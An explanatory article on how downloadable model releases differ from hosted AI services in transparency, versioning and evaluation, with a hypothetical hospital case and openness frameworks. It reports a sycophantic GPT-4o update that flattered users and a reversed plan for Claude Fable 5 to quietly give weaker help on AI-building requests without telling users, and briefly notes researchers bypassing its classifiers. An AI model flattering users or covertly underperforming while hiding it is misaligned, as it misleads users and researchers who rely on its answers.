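# How model releases differ from hosted AI services in transparency and evaluation

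## What a model release and a hosted service are

AI language models reach the public in two forms. In a model release, the developer publishes the model as files that anyone can download and run. In a hosted service, a company runs the model on its own computers and people send text to it over the internet; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Many models are now available in both forms. The form determines what outsiders can obtain and test, and so affects how much they can learn about what went into a model, how well it works and how safe it is.

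### The parts of a model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over many thousands of alternatives. A separate step then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation, so a long answer takes hundreds of rounds. Running a finished model is called inference.

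The calculation depends on the model's architecture and its weights. The architecture determines which sums the program does and in what order, and the weights are numbers that go into those sums. Developers choose the architecture, and training then sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can behave quite differently. A checkpoint is one set of weights saved at one moment. A training run usually produces many checkpoints, and a developer may publish one or several.

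Running a model takes more than its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and get all the probabilities it outputs. An outsider can then reproduce the model's behavior. Reproducing the model itself would also require the training data and training code, which most developers who publish weights don't release.

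Users of a hosted service receive none of these files. They reach the service through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. For example, a hospital's records software could send a letter to a service through its API and get back a summary.

### The 2023 statement of the distinction

A model and a hosted service are distinct things, as Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron argued in an October 2023 post for EleutherAI, a research collective that has released language models together with their data. They were objecting to an index that had scored both on one scale. They described a model as a research artefact. Its makers create it once, can document the process in a paper so that others can reproduce it, and can release the model for download under a licence. A hosted service, they wrote, is a full product.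 It may contain many models and additional processing, though the models largely determine what it is good for. One company usually maintains the service, and terms of service govern its use.

A licence comes with the downloaded files and grants permission to use them, sometimes with conditions, whereas terms of service are a contract that each user accepts in order to use the product. An operator who objects to what a user is doing can close the account the same day. A developer who suspects a breach of licence has to find out about it first and may then have to sue. The outcome would be uncertain, because the courts have not tested much of what these licences contain, as Lambert (2026) remarks in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard.

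The core of the 2023 statement still holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Michaelov and colleagues draw the same distinction on scientific grounds. Hidden instructions, filters or web search may affect a chat product's reply, so a researcher who sees only the reply cannot attribute it to the model.

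Two details are now less accurate. The term "research artefact" suits BLOOM-Z, the model from the BigScience research collaboration whose low score the four were protesting, but not Kimi K3, a commercial product whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026. According to Lambert, the Kimi K3 licence requires companies that sell inference to make a separate agreement once they pass a threshold of $20 million. The description of one company maintaining a service around its models also leaves out the many firms that now run models other people made.

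An operator can shut down a hosted service, but nobody can recall published weights. Websites can take the files down, as Bengio and colleagues note, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using and sharing it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut off GPT-5 in its API on 11 December 2026, while LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, will still run for anyone who has the files.

### From fully closed to fully open

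*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) draws on systems from 2018 to 2022 to define six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman argues that each move towards the open end makes outside audits and research easier and makes the risks harder for the developer to control.

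The version in the 2026 safety report has seven levels. Bengio and colleagues add a level for fine-tuning through an API and divide the open end of the scale according to whether the licence restricts use. They drop staged release, which describes a timetable more than a kind of access. In 2019, for example, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by publishing four sizes of the model over nine months.

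Nobody outside the developer can use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo. Slightly more open models are available only through a particular app or website. One example is the image generator Midjourney v7, where a user can do little beyond typing a request and looking at the result. An API lets other people's software call the model, which also makes large automated tests practical. Anthropic offers its Claude models through an API and does not publish their weights. The operator of an API can still track accounts, watch for risky behaviour and limit the rate of requests.

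A fine-tuning API also lets customers have the model altered. The customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, and the operator trains the model further on them. The customer can then use the altered model without ever holding its weights. Google sells this service for its Gemini models, as described in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. The safety report's example from February 2026, GPT-5, is already out of date because OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

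The next level is to release the weights themselves. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August 2026. Whoever has the files can study the model, retrain it and run it unobserved, and can also train away its safeguards. More open releases also include the training data and code. BigScience's BLOOM is one, though its licence restricts some uses. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a recent candidate for the last level, which has no such restrictions. Lambert lists it among the models whose weights, data and code are all public.

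"Open source" belongs somewhere near this end, but people disagree about where it starts. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has published one for AI that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition requires only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, not the full data. Lambert reserves "open source" for models that come with their data and code, so a model could meet the Initiative's definition but not Lambert's. "Open-weight" avoids this disagreement because it means only that people can download the weights.

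People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible. One of its examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip at the time, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eleven of them. Storing each weight in one byte instead, a form of quantization, lets the model run on eight. At about $25,000 a chip, those eight cost $200,000 before servers and electricity. Smaller models can run on a personal computer, but to use the large ones most people will rent machines or pay another company to host the model, so open weights often reach users through a company's API.

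### One model in three arrangements

It is now common for a developer to publish a model's weights and run its own service on them while other companies host the same weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) classifies DeepSeek and Alibaba as each releasing the weights of their flagship model and also running their own phone app and API. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma 4 models and also offers to fine-tune them for customers on its own cloud (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). Moonshot sets a revenue threshold for inference companies, which makes sense only if it expects other firms to host Kimi K3.

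Suppose a company called Northfield trains a model named Heron, publishes one checkpoint under a licence, and opens a service that runs the same checkpoint. A hospital wants to use Heron to summarise patients' letters.

The hospital could download Heron and run it on its own machines, so the letters would never leave the building. The hospital decides what instructions Heron gets, whether to fine-tune it on old letters, and when, if ever, to move to a newer checkpoint. Northfield learns nothing about any of this. Similarly, the EleutherAI post says that those who released BLOOM-Z had no way to know how many people it affected or in which industries. The post adds that secretly monitoring users would have breached their trust and been technically difficult, perhaps impossible. If the hospital instead installs Heron on rented cloud machines, it still controls the software, but it also has a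 contract with the cloud company and depends on that company's security.

The hospital could instead send the letters to Northfield's service. The hospital would need no special hardware and would get improvements automatically. Northfield would receive every letter, and its terms would determine what it may keep or reuse. It could also change the instructions, the filters or the model itself. If Northfield found a dangerous flaw, it could repair the service for every customer at once, but for downloaded copies it could only publish a corrected checkpoint, and people might not install it.

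The third possibility is that a host, Quayside, has downloaded Heron and sells access to it, perhaps for less than Northfield charges. Quayside now sees the letters. It may have quantized the weights to save memory or added its own instructions, and it may still sell the model as "Heron". Northfield's licence binds Quayside, and Quayside's terms of service bind the hospital, which may never have read the licence.

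| | The hospital runs its own copy | Northfield's service | Quayside's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the running copy | The hospital | Northfield | Quayside |
| Who can change it | The hospital, within the licence | Northfield | Quayside, within the licence |
| Who sees how people use it | The hospital only | Northfield, for all its customers | Quayside, for all its customers; Northfield sees nothing |
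| Which contract applies | Northfield's licence | Northfield's terms of service | Northfield's licence for Quayside; Quayside's terms for the hospital |

A document from Northfield about the Heron checkpoint is equally true in all three columns, but the hospital can learn much more from it in some than in others. In the first arrangement, it covers nearly everything except what the hospital has added itself. In the third, it describes only the files that Quayside started from, and the hospital has to rely on Quayside for information about the rest.

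### Openness and transparency

People often use "openness" and "transparency" interchangeably. Openness concerns whether people can download, run, alter and share a model, while transparency concerns what a developer or operator discloses. Wan and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least the model's weights.

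Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) allows a rough comparison because it scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. In 2025 the five companies with open-weight flagship models had a higher average score than the eight with closed ones, but much of that lead came from IBM's score of 95. DeepSeek and Alibaba, also in the open group, scored 32 and 26. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and doesn't release its flagship's weights, scored 72.

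Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek disclosed how much data it trained the model on but not which languages or subjects the data covered, and it gave outsiders no way to inspect or rebuild the data. Smith and colleagues report that scholars use the term "open-washing" when a company markets a system as open while withholding parts that people would need in order to scrutinise or reuse it.

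Model weights let outsiders test a model themselves, which a disclosure does not. Anyone who has R1's weights can measure how it behaves without asking DeepSeek for anything, although no one can extract a list of the training documents from them. Writer disclosed that its model cost about $7 million to $8 million to build, a figure that most of its competitors keep secret, but outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for it.

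## How a hosted service produces an answer and changes over time

The operator of a hosted service runs a good deal of software besides the model to answer a user's request, and it can change any part of that software on any day. Suppose the hospital asks Northfield's service to summarise a patient's letter. Most large services would handle the request in roughly the steps below, though the order varies and few operators publish the full process.

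### The path of one request

The hospital's request names a model, "Heron", and the service looks up which version that name currently refers to. When Michaelov and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the bare name could point to a different one after each release. A program that calls an API can often request a dated version, but someone using a chat app picks a name from a menu and gets whichever version it refers to that day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, each involving further training, and kept the name.

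The service then sends the request to a machine. In 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and set up some servers for very long inputs (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, September 2025). The company aims for the same quality on all of these machines. It can move traffic between them at will, and the user can't see which one answered.

A router may also choose between companies. AI Ping, a service from the company QingCheng.AI, passes requests for open-weight models to whichever host suits them. It listed 29 hosts in late 2025, of which 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, describe the choice as a calculation. The router first rules out hosts that are down, that do not support the format of the request or that cannot take an input of that length. Among the rest it looks for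 the lowest expected value of

α × wait + β × cost − γ × speed + δ × risk

where the wait is the time until the first token, and the speed is the number of tokens per second after that. Risk covers such things as timeouts, truncated inputs and the chance that the host is running something other than the advertised model. The four multipliers depend on the task, since a person in a conversation minds the wait and a program that writes long reports minds the speed. In two worked cases, routing cut the cost of the model Qwen3-32B by 37.8% and made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% faster on average, compared with using the official service directly. Li and colleagues, who work on AI Ping themselves, measured cost and speed here and do not claim that the different hosts' answers were equally good.

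A hosted service usually puts other text in front of a user's message before sending it to the model. Michaelov and colleagues believe that the great majority of closed chat services use a system prompt that users cannot see, and they name Claude as one of the few whose developer publishes any part of it. The wording matters because models are very sensitive to small differences in a prompt. Some services also add notes from a user's earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may send the model different text.

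An operator can use the system prompt to correct a model's behavior without retraining it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by editing the system prompt of its Claude app, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with the model. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so they would not have received that fix.

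Next the service may check the request with an input filter, often a classifier, a smaller AI program that sorts text into allowed and disallowed kinds. The operator can retrain the classifier or make it stricter, and the operator decides whether a blocked user gets an explanation. The checks on Anthropic's Fable models cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The hospital's request might fail because of one sentence in an attached letter.

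The model now calculates its probabilities at a numerical precision the operator chooses. Quantization, which lowers that precision, can change the output. A different chip or software version can too, because it rounds numbers differently. Michaelov and colleagues point out that operators of closed models rarely if ever disclose these details.

The operator also decides how the service picks a token from the probabilities. Few services always take the most probable token, although doing so is simple. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, in which the service adds tokens to a group, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It then draws a token at random from that group. An API may let the customer adjust some of these settings, but no large API offers fully repeatable output. The hospital could therefore send the same letter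 twice and get two different summaries from an unchanged service.

A hosted service can even change the source of randomness it uses to choose words. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that text from future Claude models would carry a watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. The service used to settle close choices between words with an ordinary random number, but will instead use a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone with the key can then estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote a passage. Readers cannot see the difference, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), and when Google tried the technique on some Gemini traffic, users' ratings did not change significantly.

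If the model calls a tool, such as a calculator or a web search, the service runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The operator chooses the tools and the search engine. Many apps show when a search was run and link to the pages, but the user may not see all the text that the model received. Search results also change from day to day, so an answer can change even when nobody has changed the service.

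An output filter may then check the answer, sometimes while the user is already reading it. If the filter flags the answer partway through, the text stops. Instead of refusing, the operator can have another model answer, which is called a fallback.

Finally, the service keeps a record, and the operator decides what it contains, how long to keep it and who may read it. The user sees only the stated policy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic to its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. It promised not to train on these records and to log whenever staff view them.

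### Claude Fable 5 and its fallbacks

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but different safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the model was good enough at hacking and biology to be dangerous if misused, so it put new classifiers in front of Fable 5, the public version. When the classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. It also answered requests flagged as possible distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor.

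Anthropic told users about these switches. In the apps, the fallback was automatic, and users saw a notice naming the model that had answered. The API blocked the request and returned a code giving the reason, and developers could choose to have another model answer. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but the rate differed greatly between users. Because the classifiers caught most requests about biology and chemistry, a biologist who selected Fable 5 at launch would mostly have been using Opus 4.8.

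Anthropic handled requests to help build frontier language models differently. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the first version of the system card on this point. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests instead of falling back to another model, but safeguards would make it less effective, and the user would not be told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't.

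The company reversed the policy within two days. It said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). On 11 June it rewrote that part of the system card and noted the revision in a list of changes. Such requests now fall back visibly to an Opus model.

A share of 0.03% is tiny, but it would have mostly affected people who build and study language models. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on code for training a model across many machines would have recorded a low score, and could not have told from the answers whether the model was weak or the operator was limiting a strong one.

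The service kept changing after that. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off the model for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, trained to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to bypass the safeguards. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

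Anthropic has changed Fable 5's filters and fallback model without needing new weights. On 6 August it updated the biology classifier on its own platforms and left Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds for later, so for a time the filters depended on where a customer had bought the model. Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, while it blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning without falling back to another model.

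### What an answer reveals about the model

The difficulty of attributing a closed service's behaviour to the model inside it is what Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem.

Suppose one service does better than another on arithmetic. It may have a better model, a calculator, a system prompt that tells the model to work step by step, or a different way of picking tokens. A researcher who sees only the final text can't tell which of these explains the difference. That hardly matters for deciding which service to buy, but it matters a great deal if the researcher wants to know whether a new training method works.

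If a hosted service produces a correct proof of a theorem, that still shows that a system of that kind can produce one, whichever part was responsible. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for showing that something is possible, and for generating solutions that someone can check independently. They also think that researchers could in principle evaluate or compare whole products if each product stayed the same for long enough. However, researchers could not explain why one product beat the other.

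Labels such as those on Fable 5 reduce the problem because they let a tester set aside the answers that came from Opus 4.8. But the labels cover only what the operator chooses to label. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to tell users in the conversation about some interventions but not about another. Its 319-page system card described the hidden intervention, so a careful tester could have known that it existed, but not which answers it had affected.

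An API also gives a researcher more control than a chat app, since the caller can write the system prompt and often leave out search and other tools. Michaelov and colleagues do not think this is enough, because the caller still cannot control the filters, the precision or some of the sampling. They suggest that operators could offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let customers configure far more of what surrounds it. They see no reliable way for outsiders to get around these limits at present. Downloadable weights largely remove the problem, because researchers can run the model alone and choose the prompt and the sampling method themselves.

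### The same name at a later date

Researchers who test a model usually assume that their results will hold the next time someone uses a model with that name. Michaelov and colleagues call the failure of this assumption the versioning problem. The operator may have replaced the weights while keeping the name, or changed the system prompt or a filter. The effects of even a modest change to the weights are hard to predict from outside, since a model's abilities can shift abruptly when its developer adds more training data of a similar kind.

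The best-known evidence that hosted models change over time is a 2023 study in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Michaelov and colleagues' summary, performance on a test of whether a number is prime varied by up to 60% between the two months. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

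Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the original test contained only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that can't tell whether a number is prime gets full marks if it always answers "prime" and none if it always answers "not prime". When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the main change between versions was which answer the model habitually gave. The original study also found that far less of GPT-4's code would run in June than in March. Much of that drop occurred because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test did not remove them before running it.

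The objection is a good one, but it concerns the model's ability and doesn't undermine the finding that its behavior changed. Software that directly ran code written by GPT-4 would have broken in June, however capable the model still was.

Operators could largely solve the versioning problem. Michaelov and colleagues ask them to let users specify an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give some assurance that users get the version they requested. They knew of no operator that did all three. Dated model names help, but the same name does not guarantee the same filters, hardware or sampling code. Researchers can report the version and the day of each test, which mainly shows readers when not to expect the same behaviour. Outsiders can sometimes detect statistically that a service has changed, but not what the operator changed.

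### Changes and faults that operators have reported

Two companies have published fairly detailed accounts of changes that made their services worse. Together, the accounts cover changes to the weights, router, sampling code, system prompt and app software.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In training the update, OpenAI scored the model's responses on several measures and adjusted its weights to favour responses that scored well. It had added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new measure, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

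The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update but did not announce it, because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. It did not publish how many people had received the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

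Three overlapping bugs, none related to training, caused Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025. One sent short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Conversations that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On Google's cloud, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted, so a researcher testing the model there would almost certainly not have noticed the problem.

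Another bug made Google's chips give high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer. The remaining bug was harder to find. Anthropic's software calculated probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, moved some of the work to 32 bits. Parts of the system then got different results for which token was most probable, and the system sometimes dropped that token altogether. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Because of this fault, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

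Anthropic began investigating because complaints continued. Its own tests had missed the faults, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules that protect users also limited which conversations its engineers could read, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. Later that month, it began clearing the model's old reasoning once when people returned to a session after an hour away, to save them money. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. In April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Several weeks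 of tests had found no harm from the line, but after the complaints the company ran a broader set, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop.

People who used the same models through the API were unaffected. Claude Code got worse for several weeks, and someone who judged the models by it would have wrongly blamed the models, which is an example of the credit assignment problem. Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but the company deliberately chose the lower reasoning setting after measuring a small loss in quality, and it explained the change to users in the program at the time.

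| Change | Part at fault | In effect | Published share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Weights | 24 to 29 April 2025 | None |
| Misrouted requests, Claude Sonnet 4 | Router | From 5 August 2025; fix deployed 4 September and complete by 16 September, later on Amazon's cloud | 0.8% of requests, 16% at the peak |
| Nonsense tokens, Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Server configuration | 25 to 28 August 2025; until 2 September for Sonnet 4 | None |
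| Lost tokens, Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably Opus 3 | Sampling code and compiler | From 25 or 26 August 2025 to 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus) | None |
| Less reasoning by default, Claude Code | App setting | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | None |
| Forgotten reasoning, Claude Code | App's handling of past turns | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | None; it required a session left idle for over an hour |
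| Limits on length, Claude Code | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | None |

Users' complaints helped uncover every fault in the table, and the companies' routine tests caught none of them before launch. Only one row has a published share. The table also relies on the companies' own accounts of problems they found and chose to write about. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail, so there have probably been other problems.

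Users learn little while a fault is in progress. On 12 September, 38 days after the misrouting began, Anthropic's status page notice *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found the root causes. The first message in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, listed three affected parts of the API and said the company was investigating, but gave no cause.

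### Retired models and fixed checkpoints

Operators eventually switch old models off, and outsiders can then no longer repeat experiments on them. Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result because OpenAI still offered both the March and June versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions from that study are no longer available, and neither are the original GPT-3 models. Michaelov and colleagues write that research on such models expires along with them. The published results remain available, but a reader who suspects a flaw in the test cannot rerun it to check. Studies of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API will soon have the same problem.

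The suspension of Fable 5 had a similar effect for nearly three weeks. After it ended, someone who repeated a coding test from early June would have faced a stricter classifier, so any difference in the result might have come from the classifier rather than the model.

A downloaded checkpoint does not change, so researchers who kept a copy can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same weights. But a developer may replace the online files or take them down, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the files and to store a copy if possible. Researchers should also report their hardware and software, because the same weights can give somewhat different answers on another machine.

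The drawback of a fixed checkpoint is that its developer cannot correct faults in copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI was able to replace the sycophantic GPT-4o for all of ChatGPT in about a day because it hosted the model. Likewise, when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic could put a new one in front of every user. The developer of a downloadable model can also publish a classifier, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

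Companies that host open-weight models can keep offering old ones for as long as customers want them. Li and colleagues found that people were still sending requests to Qwen2.5-72B in late 2025, after newer Qwen models had come out. They suggest that businesses stay with a version because they have already tested it and adapted their prompts to it. Yet a host can change its endpoint much as OpenAI or Anthropic can, so Li and colleagues identify a hosted service by model, provider and time of measurement. If the hospital gets odd summaries from Quayside's Heron one week, it cannot tell from the name whether Quayside has changed something, but it can download the checkpoint from Northfield and run the same letters through that.

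## What a model release should disclose

What a release should contain depends on what people want to do with it. To compare a host's version of Heron with the original, the hospital needs only enough files to run the model. It would need more to find out whether Northfield trained Heron on letters like the hospital's, to retrain the model without some of that text, or to repeat the tests that Northfield advertised.

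### What people need from a release

Any model release needs the weights, architecture, tokenizer and inference code. A chat model also needs its template, which marks where each message begins and ends, because models do worse when the format differs from the one they learned. Users need a licence that permits their intended use and a description of what the model is good and bad at.

Anyone with the weights and permission can fine-tune a model, but other changes require training it again from the start. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people can adapt an open-weight model but cannot rebuild it. If the hospital wanted a version of Heron that had never been trained on a certain kind of text, it would have to retrain the model, which would require the training data, the code that cleaned the data and the training code. Intermediate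 checkpoints save researchers from repeating the whole training run to see when an ability appeared.

Evaluation code lets outsiders repeat the developer's tests and clears up details that even a careful written description often leaves unclear. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 completed 36. A footnote in Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the two hours are not clock time, because Zhipu rescaled the inference time by each model's speed, taken as 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. The Italian firm noze concludes in its article *GLM-5.3* that the models had equal token budgets. But Zhipu may have divided the tokens each model wrote by its speed, in which case GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as many tokens as Kimi K3 in the same "two hours". The evaluation code would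 show which calculation Zhipu used.

Olmo 3 and GLM-5.3 are near opposite ends of current practice among downloadable models.

| Material | What it lets people do | Olmo 3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture, tokenizer | Run and fine-tune the model | Yes | Yes |
| Inference code | Run it as the developer intended | Yes | Through other groups' software |
| Training code | Repeat or change the training | Yes | No |
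| Training data | Inspect what the model learned from; train again | Yes | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Study how abilities develop | Yes | No |
| Evaluation code | Repeat the developer's tests | Yes | Detailed settings, no code |
| Licence | Know what is allowed | Apache 2.0, a standard licence | Zhipu's own |

Zhipu's *GLM-5.3* repository on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their models, is a typical weights-only release. It contains 141 weight files, about 756 gigabytes in all, plus the tokenizer, settings, chat template, licence, model card and some test results. The licence covers training code, according to noze, but the repository contains none.

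### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a document of a page or two with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups of people, instruments and conditions that might affect performance, and the card should give results for each of them separately and in combination.

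One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall average would have hidden. A card for Heron might likewise give separate results for letters about children and about adults. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some developers could not describe their training data fully, and asked them for at least basic facts about its make-up.

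Developers now use the name for much looser documents. GLM-5.3's card gives results on 16 benchmarks, with long notes on how Zhipu ran most of them, but has no section on training data, intended use or limitations. It refers readers to a technical report on GLM-5, an earlier model. That report cannot cover the later training, which by Zhipu's account produced all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2. Zhipu also writes in the card that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected, so a reader would especially want to know its intended uses and limits.

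A model card is also only a description. Northfield could write an excellent one for Heron and publish nothing else, so other frameworks cover what people can download.

### The Model Openness Framework

Matt White, Ibrahim Haddad and colleagues published the Model Openness Framework in 2024, and the Linux Foundation promotes it. The framework lists the components of a release and sorts models into three classes. A model reaches a class only if its release includes every component required for that class and the classes below it, each under a suitable open licence.

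The lowest class, Class III ("Open Model"), requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card, which describes the training data. Class II ("Open Tooling") adds the evaluation data and the code for training, inference and evaluation. Class I ("Open Science") adds the training data, the code that prepared it, the intermediate checkpoints and a research paper.

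The classes match different needs fairly well. Class III lets people use and fine-tune a model, Class II lets them check the developer's tests and see how the training worked, and Class I gives them what they need to try to reproduce it. But a developer that publishes all its data and withholds its evaluation code stays in Class III, even though researchers might prefer its release to one in Class II.

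Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 received a Class III rating in January 2025. The rating looks generous, since the class requires a data card and DeepSeek disclosed little about what the training data contained.

### The Open Source AI Definition and its data requirement

Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, released in October 2024, an AI system either qualifies as open source or does not. To qualify, the developer must give others the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system by supplying the weights, the complete code used to train and run it, and what the definition calls "data information".

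Data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must fully describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer chose, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is available publicly or from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. The developer does not have to release the data itself.

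Most of the dispute was over that exception. Some critics argue that training data serves as source code, because the weights encode statistical patterns learned from it. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software users' rights, announced in the same month that it would not call a machine-learning application free unless its training data was free too. It accepted that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records. It would still call such an application non-free, though using it might be excusable.

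The medical case is also the best argument for the exception. If Northfield had trained Heron on patients' letters, it could not lawfully publish them, and Heron could never be open source under a rule requiring the data, whatever else Northfield released. Copyright creates a similar problem. EU law lets people copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, but not republish those works as a dataset. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, discusses this problem in the Open Source Initiative's *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. The browser maker Mozilla defended the compromise because a stricter rule would have excluded a significant amount of otherwise open work, though it also wants open datasets to become more common.

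The two sides also disagree about what "source" means for a model. The definition of open-source software requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to change the program. Developers usually change a finished model by fine-tuning its weights, which suggests that the weights qualify, but fine-tuning does not change the original choice of data. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* raises the possibility that the source is the data, the weights, something else or a combination of these.

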